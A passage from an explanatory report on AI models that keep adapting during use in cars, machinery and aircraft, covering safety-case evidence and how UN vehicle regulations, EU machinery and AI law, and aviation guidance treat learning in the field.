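| No adapted parameter moves more than 0.05 from its source value | Verified code and update logs | Still holds |
| Every detector within those limits misses fewer than 0.1% of pedestrians in fog | Tests of a small sample of adapted detectors | LACKS EVIDENCE |
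| A separate LiDAR layer stops the car if the detector misses a pedestrian | Tests of the layer up to the stated fog limit | Still holds, except when the layer itself fails |

The missing evidence is about how the detector behaves across the parameter values that the limits allow. More tests of the source detector would not provide it, and neither would more proof that the parameters stay within those limits.

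Engineers could replace the unsupported claim with the weaker claim that fewer than one adaptation run in 1,000 produces a detector that breaks the 0.1% limit. By the 3/p rule, they would need 3,000 independent simulated runs with no bad detector. If each run ended with a test on 3,000 labelled foggy scenes, the tests would cover nine million scenes. At 50 milliseconds per scene, they would take one processor about 125 hours, which is feasible. The result would still depend on how closely the simulated fog resembled real fog.

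The weaker claim also leaves a risk that the rest of the argument has to cover. If 4,000 cars each adapted once a day and one run in 1,000 went wrong, there would be about four faulty detectors a day. The operator would need evidence that the LiDAR layer could protect pedestrians from those cars, or would have to test each adapted detector before letting it influence the driving.

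## What do the rules for vehicles, machines and aircraft allow?

Even with a convincing safety case, a manufacturer must satisfy the law before selling a machine that runs an adapting model. Most international vehicle rules are written for developers who test one version of the software, get it approved and leave it unchanged until the next update. European machinery law allows some learning within limits that the manufacturer sets in advance. Aviation authorities have concentrated on models that stop learning before approval.

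### Approving a vehicle and its software

In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Many of the technical requirements come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that WP.29 works under two treaties. A UN Regulation, made under the 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation (GTR), made under the 1998 treaty, is a template that each country may turn into its own law. The United States, Canada and China take part only in the 1998 treaty.

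UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires a manufacturer to have a management system that determines whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If the update does, the manufacturer needs approval for the change before sending it to the cars. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including a change to its configuration parameters.

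Test-time adaptation fits this definition badly, because the car changes its own parameters without any package. If every change counted as a new version, a car that adapted ten times a second would produce 36,000 versions an hour, too many for any authority to examine.

### How regulators came to favour frozen software

In February 2021, a WP.29 working party discussed Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). Russia proposed treating AI as ordinary software, with no AI-specific design requirements, and leaving any risks to audits. An expert from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, replied that regulators still had to deal with continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to learning across a fleet.

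In September 2022 the working party discussed *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs. Carmakers did not press for permission to let each car learn. The expert from OICA, their international association, agreed with FIA about online learning. The expert also supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN body, said that developers would need to freeze and test such software first.

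A slide in FIA Region I's *Will AI Controlled Automated Vehicles Be Safe for Road Users?* (2023) reads "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed". Another slide requires that drivers be able to reset or change whatever a system has learned from them, so the federation seems to have accepted some learning, perhaps of personal preferences such as following distance.

FIA Region I also wanted inspectors to be able to check throughout a vehicle's life whether valid AI software was installed. An inspector could check a frozen model by comparing the file in the car with the approved one. An adapted model would fail that comparison even if it was safe.

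Two months later, the industry presented CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). OICA's expert told the working party that existing regulations still worked for the ways vehicles then used machine learning. France welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. The ITU expert advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning features.

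The ITU expert also warned that new map data could make a driving system perform worse. Freezing a model's weights does not prevent this, because the model's behaviour also depends on the data it receives. OICA's expert called poisoned data a major issue. Someone can poison a frozen model by corrupting its training data, but an adapting model can also be poisoned on the road.

UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that updates from AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. This is non-binding guidance for regulators and manufacturers. The text began as a draft resolution and then became a guidance document, before WP.29 adopted it as "considerations" in June 2024. Canada and the European Commission had argued in March that it needed no endorsement, because technical progress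 would keep changing it.

Much depends on whether regulators judge "significantly" by the number of parameters changed or by the effect on driving. P²-TTA's update changed only about 0.01% of ST-P3's parameters but had a very significant effect on collisions in fog. If regulators go by the effect on driving, an update with too small an effect to need renewed certification may also be too small to help, while one that helps a great deal would need certification that can't be completed while the car is moving.

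A more recent text on AI in automotive safety systems addresses on-board training more directly. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the text defines continuous learning as incremental training during operation, and regulated safety systems do not learn this way in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which needs renewed validation, verification and assessment, and then a controlled update under Regulation 156. The summary describes this as industry practice, not as a prohibition, but a car that trains itself would not obviously fit this process.

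### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 voted for two parallel sets of rules on automated driving, GTR 26 and UN Regulation 185. The rules apply to systems that can perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain, including those that can ask a person to take over. They do not cover driver assistance that a person has to supervise throughout, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

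Manufacturers have to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech. They do this with three main instruments:

- a safety case, which an authority or assessor reviews;
- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for controlling risk from design to retirement, which auditors examine;
- monitoring in service, with reports to the authorities about significant safety events.

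UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that vehicles also need a data recorder for automated driving. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said that the rules rely more on the three instruments than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

A safety case could suit an adapting model better than a fixed test, because it can cover the source model together with its update rule. The manufacturer would still need evidence for its claims, and the separate requirements for software updates would still apply.

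Published summaries of Regulation 185 mention no rule on learning in use, but they are only a few sentences long, so the full text may contain one. The draft GTR seems to have included a statement about AI, because the industry groups CLEPA and OICA submitted *ADS* (2025), subtitled "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence", in December 2025.

The two sets of rules have different legal status. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records the vote that established GTR 26 on 24 June. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. It does not directly affect carmakers until a country adopts it.

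Regulation 185 is still legally a draft. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's member countries six months, until 30 January 2027, to object, although UN News had reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in about a month. The regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object. If it does, it will still not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it does not intend to apply it yet.

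WP.29 already expects to amend both texts in at least two rounds, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

Japan has proposed examining end-to-end systems separately. In these systems, a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's concerns include poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. Adaptation would make both problems worse, because the model may have changed again by the time investigators examine it.

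Monitoring in service could reveal some harmful adaptation. The European Commission has presented research that tested safety performance indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. If a fleet's cars began to follow other vehicles more closely after adapting, the distance measure might show it before anyone was hurt. But one badly adapted car might not show up in a fleet average, so the operator would need to check each car's figures.

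### The unfinished AI guidance

WP.29 set up a group on AI because, according to the proposal for the group (UNECE's *AI*), approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI models. The proposal also notes that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions.

The group's draft reference document lists risks across a model's life, with examples of how to manage them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the May 2026 draft included concept drift, limited failure detection and distribution shift, which is the problem adaptation is meant to solve. Canada asked for more on catastrophic forgetting, which adaptation can cause.

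Members disagreed about how much the document should contain. France wanted to keep unreliable uncertainty estimates and manipulated inputs on the list. Carmakers and suppliers proposed revising the entry on concept drift. The American carmakers' association argued that the document should state facts in neutral language and not anticipate future regulations. Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements, including test thresholds and continuous processes throughout a vehicle's life.

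UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the experts revised the draft heavily at a meeting in London in June and limited its use cases to driving functions. In UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026), they asked for more time to finish the draft and promised to deliver it by June 2027. It will be a reference document, so any binding rule on learning in use would need a further step.

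### Auditing the company instead of the model

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different way to deal with frequent changes. Each manufacturer would run an AI management system alongside its existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would examine how the company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors vehicles in operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid special AI tests for each product and re-approval of model updates.

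If a company released a new driving model every month, an authority would, under a strict reading of the present system, have to consider each release that affects an approved function. Under the Dutch plan, the authority would instead check that the company's procedure reliably rejects bad models, and the company could then release those that pass. This would shorten the delay that makes central retraining a weak way to handle new conditions.

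The argument could extend to on-board adaptation, since an update rule is also a procedure for producing new models. But the procedures listed in the Dutch plan normally involve engineers who can look at a test result and stop a release. A car that updates itself ten times a second would have to make that decision in software, without labels. So far the proposal is a presentation to the AI group, and its published summary does not mention updates that a vehicle makes to itself.

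Central updates also call for caution. An audit can show that a company has a sound procedure and usually follows it, but the company can still release a bad model. Requiring approval of each version gives a second organisation a chance to find the fault before release, though how much this helps depends on whether the authority has the skills to find it. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental transport organisation ITF, notes that AI skills are concentrated in private companies. It recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising their test scenarios so that manufacturers cannot tune a system to a known set.

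### Rules outside the UN approval system

The United States does not generally require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. No federal safety rule specific to automated driving systems was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. A company could therefore deploy an adapting model without federal approval of each version, though it would be responsible for any safety defect and still have to follow state rules.

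American rules may change. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR and on how it might relate to future American rules. Countries in the 1998 treaty are expected to start the process of adopting a new GTR, in whole or in part, and to notify WP.29 if they decide they cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. Its suggested topics include safety cases, continuous monitoring and "post-deployment enhancement", and the comment period runs until July 2027.

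China has made its own standard, GB 44721:2026, mandatory. It will apply to new types of automated vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. When a car can no longer continue safely, it must try to stop at the roadside or another safe place, or within its lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe. A car would also need this fallback after a failed adaptation, but the fallback would work only if the car could still find its lane.

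The EU already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which it amended in March 2026. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system once the UN process is complete.

### "Self-evolving behaviour" in machinery

Factory arms, warehouse robots and many walking robots come under a different European law, the Machinery Regulation of 2023. The regulation is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction to the original text. Unlike the main vehicle rules, it refers directly to machines that change their behaviour.

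Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but the regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions. The same applies to such systems when they are built into a machine. An example would be a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close.

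The requirement depends on what the learned component does. If the robot arm used machine learning only to choose its grip, and a separate fixed scanner stopped it near people, the grip software would probably not perform a safety function. The case of a walking policy, such as the one TEMPO adapts, is less clear. Its purpose is to move the robot, but a 15 kg robot that falls down a staircase can injure someone.

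The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and people disagree about whether the term covers a model that stopped learning before sale. On the narrow reading, "evolving" means that the behaviour changes during use, which excludes a frozen network. On the wide reading, the term covers any behaviour that a system learned from data rather than being programmed with it.

The text gives some support to both readings. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the narrow one, and so does the word "self", since engineers decide when to retrain a frozen model. But the regulation's preamble lists opacity and dependence on data among its reasons for stricter assessment, and frozen networks have both. Even a frozen person-detector can fail in ways its manufacturer did not foresee, which is a good reason to have it checked independently. In practice, the answer will depend on the European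 Commission's guidance and on how the assessment bodies apply it.

Both readings include a safety component that adapts in use, so the dispute matters only when a manufacturer is choosing between adapting and freezing the model. Under the narrow reading, the manufacturer could avoid the compulsory independent assessment by freezing the model, and so would have a financial reason to freeze it. Under the wide reading, a frozen model would need the assessment too, so that incentive would disappear.

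The regulation also limits what a machine may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must also record data about safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year.

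These rules resemble projection, the method from adaptive control that keeps parameters within a permitted range. For example, a robot arm could learn to move faster with a new tool as long as its speed near people stayed under a fixed limit. Complying is much harder if the person-detector itself is adapting, because limiting a deep network's weights does not guarantee that it will detect people.

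### Changes approved in advance

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal provision for a product that keeps learning. In the version adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes made by a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

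A robot manufacturer might specify that adaptation can change only 1,000 scale and shift parameters, each by no more than 0.05, and that the detector must still find at least 99.9% of people in a stored test set. The provision covers changes to both the system and its performance, so a limit on parameters is not enough and the provider must also describe how performance may change. Testing each candidate on the stored set would provide some evidence of how performance changes, but only for the conditions in the set.

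The Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and mitigate any loops that remain. Adaptation with pseudo-labels is a direct example, because the model trains on its own answers.

These provisions have little direct effect on cars and aircraft, because the 2024 Act leaves both under their own sectors' laws and most of its requirements do not apply to them directly. However, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including the provision on feedback loops, into account when it writes certain new rules for those sectors. The provision on changes determined in advance is in a different part of the Act, so a carmaker cannot assume that the new rules will include it.

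The 2024 text put machinery in the other group, to which the Act applies more fully. That may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that included postponing the obligations for high-risk systems, and the Act's treatment of machinery became part of the wider debate about overlapping rules. A robot manufacturer has to check the amended Act before relying on the 2024 provisions or their dates.

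### Learned and learning AI in aircraft

Aviation authorities certify a specific design and then control changes to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Learned AI finishes training before it enters service and stays fixed until engineers release another version, whereas learning AI continues to change while the aircraft is operating.

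Engineers can test a model that has finished training before approval and treat any later version as a design change. If a model keeps learning in flight, assurance has to continue in flight too, because the design in use is no longer the one the authority examined. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, and it neither bans learning AI nor provides a way to certify it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a similar choice in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and leaves online learning for later. EASA has since begun formal rulemaking, so an applicant would need to check whether the newer texts keep that limit.

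Test pilots have flown controllers that learn, including the neural network on NASA's F-15, but permission for a research flight is much narrower than certification for passenger service. The ASTM standard for drones and other aircraft includes an autopilot that keeps learning, with a verified recovery function as a safeguard. An applicant could propose this design, but an industry standard does not by itself authorize flight.

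### The sectors compared

| Sector | Learning in use | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles under UN approval | Restricted | Changes to approved software need approval before deployment |
| Road vehicles in the United States | Not addressed by a specific federal rule | Manufacturer is responsible for safety defects |
| Machinery in the EU | Permitted within limits | Independent assessment if the learning system performs a safety function |
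| Aircraft in the United States and EU | Not addressed by the 2024 guidance on certification | No established method for assuring a model that changes in flight |

How the rules treat a method also depends on what they count as a change. RMA, the walking controller with fixed weights and an internal state, runs the same software throughout its life. A vehicle controller of this kind could respond to a heavy load without changing its approved software version. Machinery law refers to evolving behaviour, not to weights, so a strict assessor might still ask whether RMA's adjustments count as evolving behaviour.

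Refreshed normalisation statistics are harder to classify. Refreshing them involves no training objective, and a manufacturer could compare it to a camera's automatic exposure, which also adjusts to the scene by a fixed calculation. But the new statistics replace numbers that were part of the tested model, and an unbalanced batch of images can make the model's results much worse.

Tent's update is a fixed calculation too, and an authority could approve its code once. Tent differs in that it optimises an objective and keeps the result, which is incremental training in the field. Vehicle regulators have so far expected manufacturers to avoid such training.
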